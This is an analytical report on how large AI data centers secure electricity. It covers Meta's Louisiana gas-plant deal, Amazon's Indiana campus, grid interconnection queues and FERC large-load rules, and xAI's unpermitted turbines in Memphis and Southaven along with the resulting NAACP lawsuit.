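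In October 2025 Meta announced that a joint venture would own the data center, with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital holding 80%. Meta now rents the campus on four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. Miller (2026), in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, argued for the two objecting groups that this leaves customers without an enforceable guarantee. Entergy's contract is with a company called Laidley. Meta had guaranteed Laidley's debts as its parent, but the joint venture is now Laidley's parent.

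Miller's argument probably goes too far. Laidley still owes Entergy payments for 15 years whatever Meta does with its lease, and a guarantee doesn't automatically lapse when the guarantor sells the company. But the guarantee has a cap, and neither Laidley nor its new parent appears to have many assets besides the data center. Entergy told the commission it had a legal opinion on the guarantee but didn't file it. According to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*, the commission declined to investigate.

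The contract for the seven new plants would run for 20 years. Entergy estimates that about 75% of the cost of the plants and batteries would be paid off by then, leaving roughly $3.4 billion unpaid. It also calculates that Meta's payments would exceed the cost of serving it by $1.9 billion over those 20 years, or by $991 million if Meta then left. Arbaje points out that a 3.5% rise in costs would eliminate the smaller benefit, and that the first phase's construction costs rose by more than that in a single revision. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta's minimum payments include construction costs and may rise with them. The minimum payments don't include fuel, so if Meta used less electricity than it forecast, other customers would pay more of the fixed cost of reserving pipeline capacity.

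Meta could easily afford to remove most of this risk. At Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, 5 GW of computing would cost about $220 billion, and $3.4 billion is about 1.5% of that. Louisiana's officials either thought Meta would go elsewhere or didn't press hard. Commissioner Foster Campbell, whose district includes the site, said that nothing was bulletproof and that the jobs were worth the risk. Sisung thought it possible but unlikely that customers would have to pay for abandoned plants.

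The objectors included large companies as well as environmental groups. ExxonMobil, Dow and about 26 other industrial firms warned that the first phase alone would increase Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by roughly 30%. Hand replied that a household's monthly bill would rise or fall by about a dollar. Outsiders can't easily check such forecasts. In August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to hand over evidence about its jobs and power demand, but the commission overruled the judge by three votes to one (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy have appealed (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*).

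The commission was also unusually close to the utility. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Hand twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, including one in support of the Meta project.

### New Carlisle and the advantage of being early

New Carlisle's electricity comes from Indiana Michigan Power. Amazon dealt with the utility, so Anthropic didn't have to. Amazon broke ground in October 2024, and the site passed 1 GW of facility power 17 months later, in March 2026, assuming a PUE of 1.2. Entergy needs much longer than that to build a combined-cycle plant, so the first gigawatt almost certainly came from existing power plants and transmission lines.

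Amazon started building an $11 billion campus while the utility and its customers were still negotiating terms, so it must have been confident of getting power. In November 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft reached a settlement with the utility and consumer advocates, who celebrated it, according to Indiana Public Media's *Ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* (2024). Indiana Michigan Power (2025) announced the state commission's order on the settlement the following February. The terms apply to new or expanded sites of at least 70 MW, or 150 MW across one company's sites. Utility Dive reported that a customer needs the commission's approval to cut its contracted peak by more than 20%. The settlement left the division of costs among customers to later cases.

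One explanation for the fast sites of 2024–26 is that their owners secured grid power before the rush. Amazon's later projects in Indiana support this, because Amazon now has to pay for new power plants and wait years for its full supply. A different utility, Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), will start deliveries to these projects in 2027 and reach 2.4 GW only at the end of 2032, according to Megaproject. Energy-Storage.news reported that NIPSCO plans to supply them with two 1.3 GW gas plants and a large battery, which Amazon will fund.

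But Hyperion is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Entergy sought approval for Meta's plants in the same month that Amazon broke ground at New Carlisle, and Meta is still waiting. By then AEP Ohio, which has the same parent company as Indiana Michigan Power, had stopped signing data center contracts in central Ohio. In 2024, being early helped a developer only if it found a utility with spare capacity. The explanation also doesn't cover all the largest sites, because OpenAI's site at Abilene started on its own gas generation and xAI relied heavily on turbines in Memphis.

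Amazon may not be able to build another project like the one in New Carlisle nearby. Dan Schaetzle, the county council president, said that a later Amazon development would not be in the county and that the council would probably reject another developer's proposal, according to Construction Owners.

### What each party could have refused

Entergy and Indiana Michigan Power had the most influence before either developer had committed much money to a site. The commissions and local governments could have stopped or delayed the projects later.

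| Party | What it could have refused | When |
|---|---|---|
| Entergy Louisiana | To apply early and seek an exemption from bidding | Before October 30, 2024 |
| Louisiana commission | The exemption and the first three plants | August 20, 2025 |
| Energy Transfer | To build the lateral and carry the gas | Before November 2025 |
| Federal pipeline regulator | The lateral | After the filing in July 2026 |
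| Louisiana commission | The seven additional plants | December 16, 2026, unless a judge stops the vote |
| Indiana Michigan Power | To promise existing capacity to New Carlisle | Probably before October 2024 |
| Indiana commission | The settlement on terms for large loads | February 2025 |
| County government at New Carlisle | Local approval for the campus | Before construction |

Landowners have less power to refuse. They can decline to sell land for the new power lines, but *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some say Entergy is threatening to use eminent domain, the legal power to take land in return for compensation. Meta rejected the idea of cutting its demand for a few peak hours a year, and Entergy didn't pursue it, though it might have reduced the number of plants Meta needed.

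The Louisiana commission's strongest remaining veto applies only to the expansion. If the commission voted no on December 16, Meta would still have the three plants already approved, which could supply roughly enough power for the campus that Epoch AI projects for 2028.

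## Waiting for a grid connection: the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and federal rules

Amazon could bring New Carlisle up to a gigawatt in 17 months because the utility almost certainly had spare capacity. A developer that asks for a gigawatt today usually joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a utility or grid operator to study and approve them. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a report for a nonprofit association of grid engineers, notes that even an approved project may wait years for new lines and equipment before it can draw its full power.

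### From application to first power

Thomas and Matevosyan divide the process into seven steps, but only a minority of American utilities and grid operators have all seven.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early talks | The developer describes its plans, and the utility explains its requirements and likely dates |
| Application | The developer submits the location, peak demand, technical models and a deposit |
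| Screening | The utility looks for nearby lines at the right voltage and for obvious obstacles |
| System impact study | Engineers simulate the load's effect on the network and list the upgrades it requires |
| Facilities study | Engineers design the substation, the protective equipment and the connecting lines |
| Agreement | Both sides sign terms on cost, schedule and operation |
| Construction | They order equipment, build, test and energize the site |

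The impact study begins with a load-flow simulation, which calculates how much power each line would carry. The network has to survive the loss of any one line without overloading the others. Suppose three lines feed a substation, each able to carry 800 MW, and existing customers there use 900 MW. Together the lines can carry 2,400 MW, which seems to leave 1,500 MW for a data center. But if one line fails, the other two can carry only 1,600 MW, so the real room is:

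2 × 800 MW − 900 MW = 700 MW

A 1 GW data center would need a fourth line or would have to cut its demand by 300 MW whenever a line failed. Adding the line could take years, but a promise to cut demand takes effect as soon as the grid operator can rely on it. Much of the recent reform in PJM and Texas is meant to make such promises enforceable.

Stability studies cover the seconds after a fault. In July 2024, a routine fault on a line in northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid suddenly lost more than 1,500 MW of demand, and some of it took hours to come back. The data centers' equipment was designed to disconnect after a set number of voltage disturbances, and it did, but nobody had modeled what would happen if they all disconnected together. Rapid swings in demand are another problem, because they can damage generators. The demand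 of one large electronic load in Texas swung by about 50 MW, 23 times a second.

Most utilities designed their procedures for customers below 50 to 100 MW and never asked them for the data needed to predict such behavior. So part of the delay comes from engineers working out how to study a new kind of customer. A developer with enough money could hire more engineers to help, but the utility would still have to accept their work.

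Equipment shortages can also delay a connection. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a utility says it can deliver power in 2027, then later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers sooner. The developer may have posted a large deposit by then, but the utility often pays no penalty for being late. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which also sells research on alternatives to the grid.

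The wait also depends on the type of utility. A utility that owns its power plants and operates outside any grid operator's market can run the studies itself and decide internally. In a market such as PJM, the utility and the grid operator have to coordinate their studies. A rural cooperative may need a board vote, since a single data center can use more electricity than all its existing members combined.

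### Power plants and data centers wait in different queues

A new power plant joins a queue that the grid operator usually runs under federal rules, while a data center normally applies to the local utility. The two processes are easy to confuse because they involve similar studies and affect each other. A region that connects data centers faster than power plants eventually runs short of firm capacity.

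Records are better for the power plant queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which collects them nationally, found that plants completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, up from less than two years for those completed in 2008. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was running by the end of 2024, and they had withdrawn 77%.

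PJM has been clearing its backlog of connection requests in batches. In December 2025, PJM (2025) told FERC that its second batch contained about 30.5 GW of proposed plants and that it would finish the batch by February 2027. Many of the plants' owners applied in 2020 or 2021, so they will have waited more than five years for an agreement.

Developers often cancel projects even after signing a grid connection agreement. By mid-2026, about 57 GW of projects in PJM had finished their studies and received or signed agreements, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. But since 2020, developers had canceled about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. The main causes were permit denials, late equipment and failed financing, which faster studies wouldn't have prevented.

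PJM now has an expedited interconnection track for a few large power projects. It can consider up to ten expedited requests a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). Each project must provide at least 250 MW, and PJM began taking applications on July 31, 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. An AI developer that wants to sponsor a power plant can save years of waiting for a connection if it gets one of the ten places, but the plant still takes as long to build.

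There is no comparable national record of how long large-load customers wait or how many give up. The size of the queues is better known. ERCOT's queue in Texas contained over 410 GW in March 2026, nearly five times the network's peak demand in August 2023. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, had about 13 GW. This roughly thirtyfold difference is probably due more to how each region counts requests than to Texas's popularity with developers.

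Data centers made up nearly 88% of the projects in ERCOT's queue. If their share of the capacity was similar, they accounted for about 360 GW of requests in Texas alone. A month earlier, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted only 176 GW of planned data centers in the entire country. On those figures, at least half of the data center capacity requested in Texas was for projects that nobody was visibly planning to build.

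### How speculative requests slow everyone

A developer that doesn't know which utility will connect it fastest has a good reason to apply to several, and may even file more than one application for the same building. Landowners also apply, hoping to sell a site with a place in the queue.

Each request takes engineers' time, but the bigger problem is that the studies depend on each other. In the example above, a speculator asks for 700 MW and takes all the spare room on the three lines. The next applicant, a real data center, learns it must pay for a fourth line. If the speculator then withdraws, the utility has to study the second project again, because the fourth line may no longer be needed. With dozens of projects in the queue, one withdrawal can change the results for all the projects behind it.

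False requests also distort planning for the whole region. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, warned in *Commissioner Rosner’s Remarks Large Load Show Cause Orders* (2026) that planners who model projects that are never built count demand twice and push up prices. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers. Its capacity prices are already high, partly because of such forecasts.

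AEP Ohio is the best test so far of whether stricter rules help. The utility stopped signing new data center customers in March 2023, when it faced an expected 30 GW of extra demand, according to the law firm Vorys. Requests kept coming, and by mid-2024 they totaled 35 GW, mostly from projects without land. A serious developer that arrived the month the freeze began had to wait 28 months before it could apply.

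The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ended the freeze in July 2025. Under the new tariff, an applicant must name a site that it owns or has the exclusive right to, and pay for a study. If it cancels or delays by more than a year, it must reimburse all of AEP Ohio's construction costs. Unless its credit is strong, it must also post collateral worth half of its minimum payments. If it leaves early, it owes three years of payments.

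Developers had 45 days to make formal requests. They asked for 13,023 MW at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, which is 43% of that amount and about a sixth of the mid-2024 requests. The signed projects are expected to be in service by 2030.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks this proves less than AEP Ohio claims. It argues that the original figures were inflated and that the utility has merely admitted the real demand, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. The association is probably right about much of the 35 GW. But AEP Ohio couldn't identify the real projects until it charged them for their places in line, so the association's point also supports the tariff. Some of the missing demand may come from real projects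 that are no longer waiting for a utility. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid.

Even with the tariff, a newcomer can't easily get a gigawatt in Ohio. Including the 12,219 MW signed before the new rules, AEP Ohio has 17,861 MW of data center contracts. The peak demand of all its customers together has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years. A developer applying now has to wait behind customers who have money at stake and whose contracts total about twice that peak.

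### Connecting directly to a power plant: the Susquehanna dispute

A developer can try to avoid the queue by building next to an operating power plant. In March 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The campus was designed to grow to 960 MW. The plant's connection agreement with PJM allowed it to supply 300 MW directly to the campus, and PJM asked FERC to let that rise to 480 MW.

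Two large utility companies, AEP and Exelon, objected. They argued that the campus would depend on the grid for stability and backup while avoiding the charges that fund it, which would cost other customers up to $140 million a year. Talen replied that there should be no transmission charge for electricity that never enters the transmission system. Both arguments have some merit, but a data center that relies on the grid to keep its nuclear plant synchronized and to help when the plant stops is using the grid, even if it draws little power from it.

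FERC rejected the increase in November 2024 by two votes to one. The majority held that PJM hadn't shown why this plant needed special terms. The decision left developers without a standard way to get such arrangements approved, though it didn't ban them. In June 2025, Amazon and Talen signed a 1,920 MW contract that moves the supply onto the grid.

In February 2025 FERC opened a broader case about PJM's rules, and in December it found them inadequate. It based its authority on the transmission service that a directly connected data center necessarily uses, while leaving retail sales to the states, as JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains. FERC (2026) reviewed the decision in June and kept its central requirement that PJM offer three kinds of transmission service:

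- Network service covers the data center's full demand, like that of an ordinary customer. An interim version lets the data center start before the necessary upgrades are complete, on the condition that the operator can cut it off.
- Firm contract demand covers a fixed number of megawatts. A 1 GW data center might reserve 200 MW and promise never to draw more than that from the grid, even when its power plant fails.
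- Non-firm contract demand also has a fixed limit, but the operator can interrupt it.

These options suit developers that are willing to lose power occasionally. A company training a model can pause and resume from a saved copy, so it may accept interruptions that a hospital or bank would not. Losing power for a few hours a year would still cost it money, but far less than waiting two years for a connection.

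FERC has ruled out the fastest shortcut, in which a developer takes over the output of an existing plant, such as a nuclear plant, before the grid is upgraded. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades that keep the network reliable are in service, and the plant's owner pays for them. The developer therefore needs either upgrades, which take years, or a new plant.

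PJM is also limiting the older practice of letting customers subtract their own generation from the demand used to calculate their grid charges. It proposed to end this for on-site generators above 50 MW, with a transition period until December 18, 2028, according to CES's *PJM Responds to FERC’s December Order on Co-Located Load*. In June 2026 FERC told PJM to base the threshold on the customer's load instead of the generator's size, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). A gigawatt data center exceeds the threshold on either measure.

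That FERC order settled the main rates and terms for the three services. But PJM asked for 90 more days to meet some of the requirements and included further changes in a large filing in November. Two years after the Susquehanna decision, a developer knows roughly what it can ask for but can't be sure of the final procedure.

### Texas: fees, curtailment and Batch Zero

Texas moved faster because its legislature and one state commission can change the rules for ERCOT without a federal proceeding. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, applies mainly to new loads of 75 MW or more. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for its initial study and show that it controls the site. It must also disclose whether it has made similar requests elsewhere in the state, a rule aimed at duplicates.

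The fee is trivial for anyone serious about building a large data center. It hasn't stopped speculation either, since ERCOT's queue passed 410 GW nine months after the law took effect. Ohio's queue shrank under a tariff that requires money in proportion to the power requested. The comparison is imperfect because Texas regulators were still writing detailed rules under the law, but it suggests that small fees don't discourage speculation the way large commitments do.

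Senate Bill 6 also applies after a data center connects. In an emergency, utilities must be able to cut off data centers that connected after 2025, either before other customers or along with them. When the grid is close to running short of power, ERCOT can order those with enough backup generation to switch to it. A developer with a Texas connection therefore has grid power nearly all the time, but might lose it on the hottest afternoon or coldest night of the year.

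Meanwhile, ERCOT has been changing how it studies requests. Under the old method, a transmission company studied each large load separately, and the results could become obsolete as soon as another gigawatt project signed up nearby. ERCOT will now study projects in groups, starting with Batch Zero, to work out their combined needs and divide the available capacity among them. According to Thomas and Matevosyan, the batch method was still being finalized in June 2026. The method also covers data centers that combine their own generation with a grid connection.

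By late 2025, ERCOT had approved, over several years, a total of roughly 7.5 GW of large loads to start drawing power. That is less than 2% of the 410 GW in its queue in March 2026. The percentage exaggerates how hard it is for a serious project to get approved, because many requests were speculative or were for dates years away.

Senate Bill 6 gives the state commission 180 days to approve, reject or attach conditions to a deal that puts a data center beside an existing power plant. In Freestone County, the 1,099 MW gas plant still has 339 MW left for the grid when the 760 MW data center runs at full power. ERCOT can call back the other 760 MW within 30 minutes, so the grid can still use the whole plant when it most needs power, and the data center gets its connection quickly.

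A developer that owns enough backup generation could accept these terms fairly easily, but it would then have paid for two power supplies for the same computers. This makes the choice between a grid connection and an independent plant less clear.

### The federal large-load proceeding

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. FERC opened docket RM26-4, with a deadline of April 30, 2026. Wright proposed standard procedures and agreements. He also suggested studying large loads together with nearby power plants, because building a new plant beside a new data center may reduce the number of lines either needs.

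FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). Commenters disagreed even on the definition of a large load. CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?* reports that some accepted Wright's threshold of 20 MW, while others wanted 50, 100 or 300 MW. The states' authority over retail customers was a harder problem than the definition.

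On April 16 FERC said that it intended to act, and on June 18 it issued separate orders to six grid operators. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the one addressed to PJM, finds that PJM's existing rules appear to be unjust or discriminatory. It suggests a threshold of 50 MW for customers connected above 69 kilovolts. PJM and its transmission owners had to defend their rules or propose changes covering:

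- how a utility applies for transmission service on behalf of a large load, and how PJM studies the request;
- who pays for upgrades, and how other customers avoid paying if the load never arrives;
- cheaper or faster service for loads that agree to limit their use of the grid;
- the treatment of power plants close to large loads.

The first item avoids the argument over states' rights because it covers only the transmission service that a utility buys for the data center. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, observe that this went less far than the administration wanted. The narrower scope was probably safer, because a national rule that took over retail connections would have invited years of litigation.

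The orders bind only the six grid operators, as the research group RMI notes, although FERC encourages other utilities to follow. Those six serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. The orders cover Amazon's site in Indiana and Meta's in Louisiana, but not Abilene or Memphis. FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting agreements that developers had already signed or nearly finished, which protects companies that acted early.

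Grid operators originally had until August 17 to respond to FERC. In July PJM (2026) asked for a 90-day pause, and the operators filed their plans in mid-November. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes sweeping proposals from five of them. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to combine its reviews of power plants and large loads, while others focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity.

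PJM's Fast Energization plan would cut the study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Applicants would get initial results quickly and then have to put up money sooner, which should remove speculative projects before the detailed studies begin. Data centers could use interim service while the utility builds their upgrades.

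Some large customers object. Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that a combined "mega queue" would slow both power plants and customers. That is a real risk, since a problem with one group could hold up the other. But data centers and the plants that will supply them are now studied separately, so each study relies on guesses about the other's results. A combined review seems worth the risk if PJM can enforce the early payments. PJM's record with deadlines is a better reason to doubt the plan than Miller's objection.

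The curtailment plan that FERC mostly rejected in October would have applied from June 2027 to new loads of at least 50 MW. FERC objected that the plan intruded on state authority and might discriminate between customers. The November plan has a better chance of approval because it relies on service that customers choose.

SPP, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, is further along because it started earlier. In January 2026, FERC approved SPP's special process for large loads, under which studies should take about 90 days when a data center is paired with generation. In June, FERC approved a second SPP service, for loads that accept conditions on their supply. SPP has less data center demand than PJM, so its procedures are untested at PJM's level of demand.

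By early December 2026, FERC had issued no national rule in docket RM26-4 and had not decided on PJM's plan. PJM asked for an order within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. That is almost 17 months after Wright's letter, about as long as Amazon took to build its first gigawatt at New Carlisle. If FERC approves the plan by then and the first reviews begin immediately, their results would arrive in spring 2028, and the upgrades they call for would still have to be built.

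### Emergency orders and federal land

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order power plants to run in an emergency without going through FERC. Each order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. Since May 2025 the department has used this power to stop old plants from closing, including the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. These orders preserve capacity for a whole region, but they don't give a particular data center a substation or a place in the queue. None appears to have determined the connection date of any of the largest AI sites.

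The department can also use the same authority against data centers' interests. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers, which relieved the grid.

The federal government can help developers more directly by leasing them land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The leases don't require a county rezoning vote, and some of the sites have transmission lines that once served nuclear facilities with high power demand. But none of the largest operating or planned AI data centers is on these sites. A developer there would avoid some local opposition but would still need either power from a utility or turbines and an air permit to generate its own.

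## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: turbines before permits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come closer than any other large developer to building first and getting permission later. In Memphis, Tennessee, and then across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, it powered its computers with gas turbines that had no air permits. The company is now part of SpaceX, which renamed it SpaceXAI, but the lawsuit over the turbines still names xAI.

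### Colossus 1

Utilities told Musk's team that connecting its first large cluster would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Instead of waiting, xAI took over a former Electrolux factory in Memphis and brought in generators on trailers. The generators began arriving in June 2024, and the first computers were running by September. In a letter to Musk about Memphis and Southaven, Democratic congressman Frank Pallone wrote that there were at least 16 turbines by June 12 and that many turbines had started up without any air permit (Pallone, 2026).

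Aerial photographs later showed 35 turbines. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15. By then the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was supplying 150 MW, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Based on satellite images, Cleanview thinks the second substation is now complete. xAI has since removed most of the turbines, leaving 12 that total about 198 MW.

So Colossus 1 became a case of bridge power. MLGW was delivering the first 150 MW by May 2025, so the turbines gave xAI a head start of at most eight months on that part of the supply. But if an idle gigawatt wastes about $630 million a month, an idle 150 MW wastes about $95 million a month, or about $750 million over eight months.

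### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the state line

On March 7, 2025, xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis for its second data center. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that by August 22 the company had installed 119 chillers, enough to cool roughly 200 MW. They calculate that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to do the same.

The electricity came a little later than the cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes several turbines that were in place in early September but not fully connected, and dates the first 239 MW of IT power to October 19. That is seven and a half months after the purchase, still very fast. The site then grew along with its supply of turbines:

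| Date | IT power at Colossus 2 | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | None yet | 18 |
| Late 2025 | 239 MW | 27, with 495 MW of capacity |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 46, by the state regulator's count |
| Mid-May 2026 | Not estimated | 59, by Cleanview's count, with about 1,300 MW |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 57, according to court filings |
| Later in summer 2026 | 946 MW | 69, according to xAI |

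The counts don't agree perfectly because some come from satellite images and others from documents. IT power was still about 946 MW in November.

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant it had bought, and ran medium-voltage power lines across the state border to the warehouse in Memphis. The first Colossus site had provoked a lot of opposition in Memphis, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that no turbines for the second would be in the city. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

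In Southaven, xAI had a different regulator but was still subject to the federal Clean Air Act, which each state enforces through a plan approved by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary, and that the company could run them for up to 12 months without a permit. xAI therefore had the state's consent before it started in Southaven, but without the public comment, pollution modeling and federal requirements that come with a permit for a large plant.

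xAI could move this fast because it rented turbines. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which leases out gas turbines, had a fleet of about 600 MW in 2025, of which some 400 MW served xAI. xAI's orders from Solaris, including the turbines already in use, totaled about 1,140 MW, and a joint venture between the two companies was to own 900 MW of this. Solaris expected to have all of it running by the second quarter of 2027, but Southaven alone had about 1.3 GW a year earlier, so xAI must have found many turbines elsewhere. SpaceX also agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

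### When a power plant needs an air permit

American air regulators look first at a plant's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year. They assume it runs at full power for all 8,760 hours unless a legally enforceable limit restricts it. They also add up all the equipment on a site, so an owner can't escape the rules by using many small turbines instead of a few big ones.

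| Route | Who can use it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Portable-engine exemption | The owner of an engine that stays in one place for less than 12 months | No permit as a stationary source |
| Minor-source permit | A plant that cannot reach the major-source threshold | State review, usually within months |
| Synthetic-minor permit | A plant that could reach the threshold but accepts an enforceable cap | State review, plus records showing that it stays under the cap |
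| Major-source review | A plant whose potential emissions reach the threshold | Best available pollution controls, air-quality modeling and public comment, often taking a year or more |

In areas that meet federal air standards, the threshold for major-source review is normally 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. It drops to 100 tons for 28 listed industries, including large power plants that use steam. A combined-cycle plant is therefore usually subject to the 100-ton threshold, while a less efficient plant with only gas turbines is subject to the 250-ton threshold. Either kind of plant needs a separate federal operating permit at 100 tons a year. The thresholds are lower in areas that don't meet the standards.

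For gas turbines, the pollutant that matters most is usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. Suppose a 250 MW plant burns 10 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for turbines without a steam cycle. With basic pollution controls, its exhaust contains about 25 parts per million (ppm) of NOx, or 0.092 pounds per MMBtu of gas. Over a year at full power:

250 MW × 8,760 hours × 10 MMBtu per MWh × 0.092 pounds ÷ 2,000 pounds per ton ≈ 1,010 tons

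That is four times the 250-ton threshold. The owner could stay under the threshold by promising to run the plant for less than a quarter of the year, but a data center needs power all the time. Better burners might cut NOx in the exhaust to 9 ppm, or about 360 tons. Selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water, can reach 2 ppm, or about 80 tons. With a catalyst and an enforceable cap, the plant could qualify as a synthetic minor source.

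If turbines emit NOx at 2 ppm, up to about 770 MW of them can run constantly within the 250-ton annual threshold for major-source review. A developer could therefore power a fairly large data center without that review, but only by buying catalysts and getting a state permit before construction. Other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide, might reach the threshold first.

Portable engines are exempt from all of this. The exemption suits construction generators and pumps, which move from job to job, and an owner can't restart the 12 months by replacing an engine with another that does the same work. In January 2026 EPA issued new emission standards for gas turbines, with easier limits for temporary ones that stay at a site for up to 24 months, but it declined to treat turbines as portable engines. Under that reading, the emissions from a turbine on a trailer count toward the site's total from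 the first day, and the easier limits don't replace the permit.

In March 2026, after more than seven months of review, Mississippi gave xAI a permit for a permanent plant at Southaven with 41 turbines and about 1.2 GW of capacity. With 2 ppm of NOx in its exhaust, such a plant would emit roughly 400 tons of NOx a year at full power, too much for a minor-source permit. By mid-May, none of the permanent turbines were in place, and the Southern Environmental Law Center had appealed the permit.

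Without the temporary turbines, xAI could not have generated any power at Southaven until Mississippi issued this permit. By then, Colossus 2 had been running for about five months.

xAI later agreed to an order from the state regulator that requires it to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to xAI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*. The permanent plant was behind schedule, so the regulator let some of the temporary turbines stay five months beyond their original 12, as Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, reports. It is hard to see how an exemption for engines that stay less than a year covers those extra months.

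### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators don't act. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, alleging that they had installed 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without a permit (NAACP, 2026). On May 6, the NAACP asked for an injunction to stop the turbines during the case.

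The plaintiffs estimated in their complaint that the turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. Under the assumptions above, that is around 21 ppm, which is believable for turbines without catalysts. By November their estimate had risen to more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, roughly in line with the number of turbines that xAI had added. Both figures are estimates of what the plant could emit at full power, not measurements, and no court has adopted them.

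xAI had several defenses. It argued that the turbines were mobile and exempt, and that it had relied on the state's written approval. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. As for the pollution itself, xAI pointed out that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It says that monitoring and modeling show that the turbines haven't caused violations, and that it is adding catalysts to its mobile turbines.

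Clean air across the area is relevant to how much harm the turbines have done, but it doesn't settle whether they needed a permit, because the 250-ton threshold applies to areas where the air is already clean.

The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June and asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on national security grounds. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told the court that the military relied on a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had used it in attacks on Iran. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) report in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* that EPA joined the request in July.

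The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit before the judge had ruled on the request. It complained that she was in effect refusing to let it join the case, and asked the appeals court to pause the proceedings. xAI supported the appeal in a brief on October 12, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes. xAI wrote that if the court granted an injunction, Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the company would lose billions of dollars.

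That claim seems too strong. Colossus 1 appears to have about 300 MW of grid power. Anthropic gets part of the computing capacity at both sites, for which it agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month. xAI could probably keep a model for the military running at Colossus 1 if it were willing to disappoint other customers. But it could not move everything, and a sudden shutdown would be disruptive.

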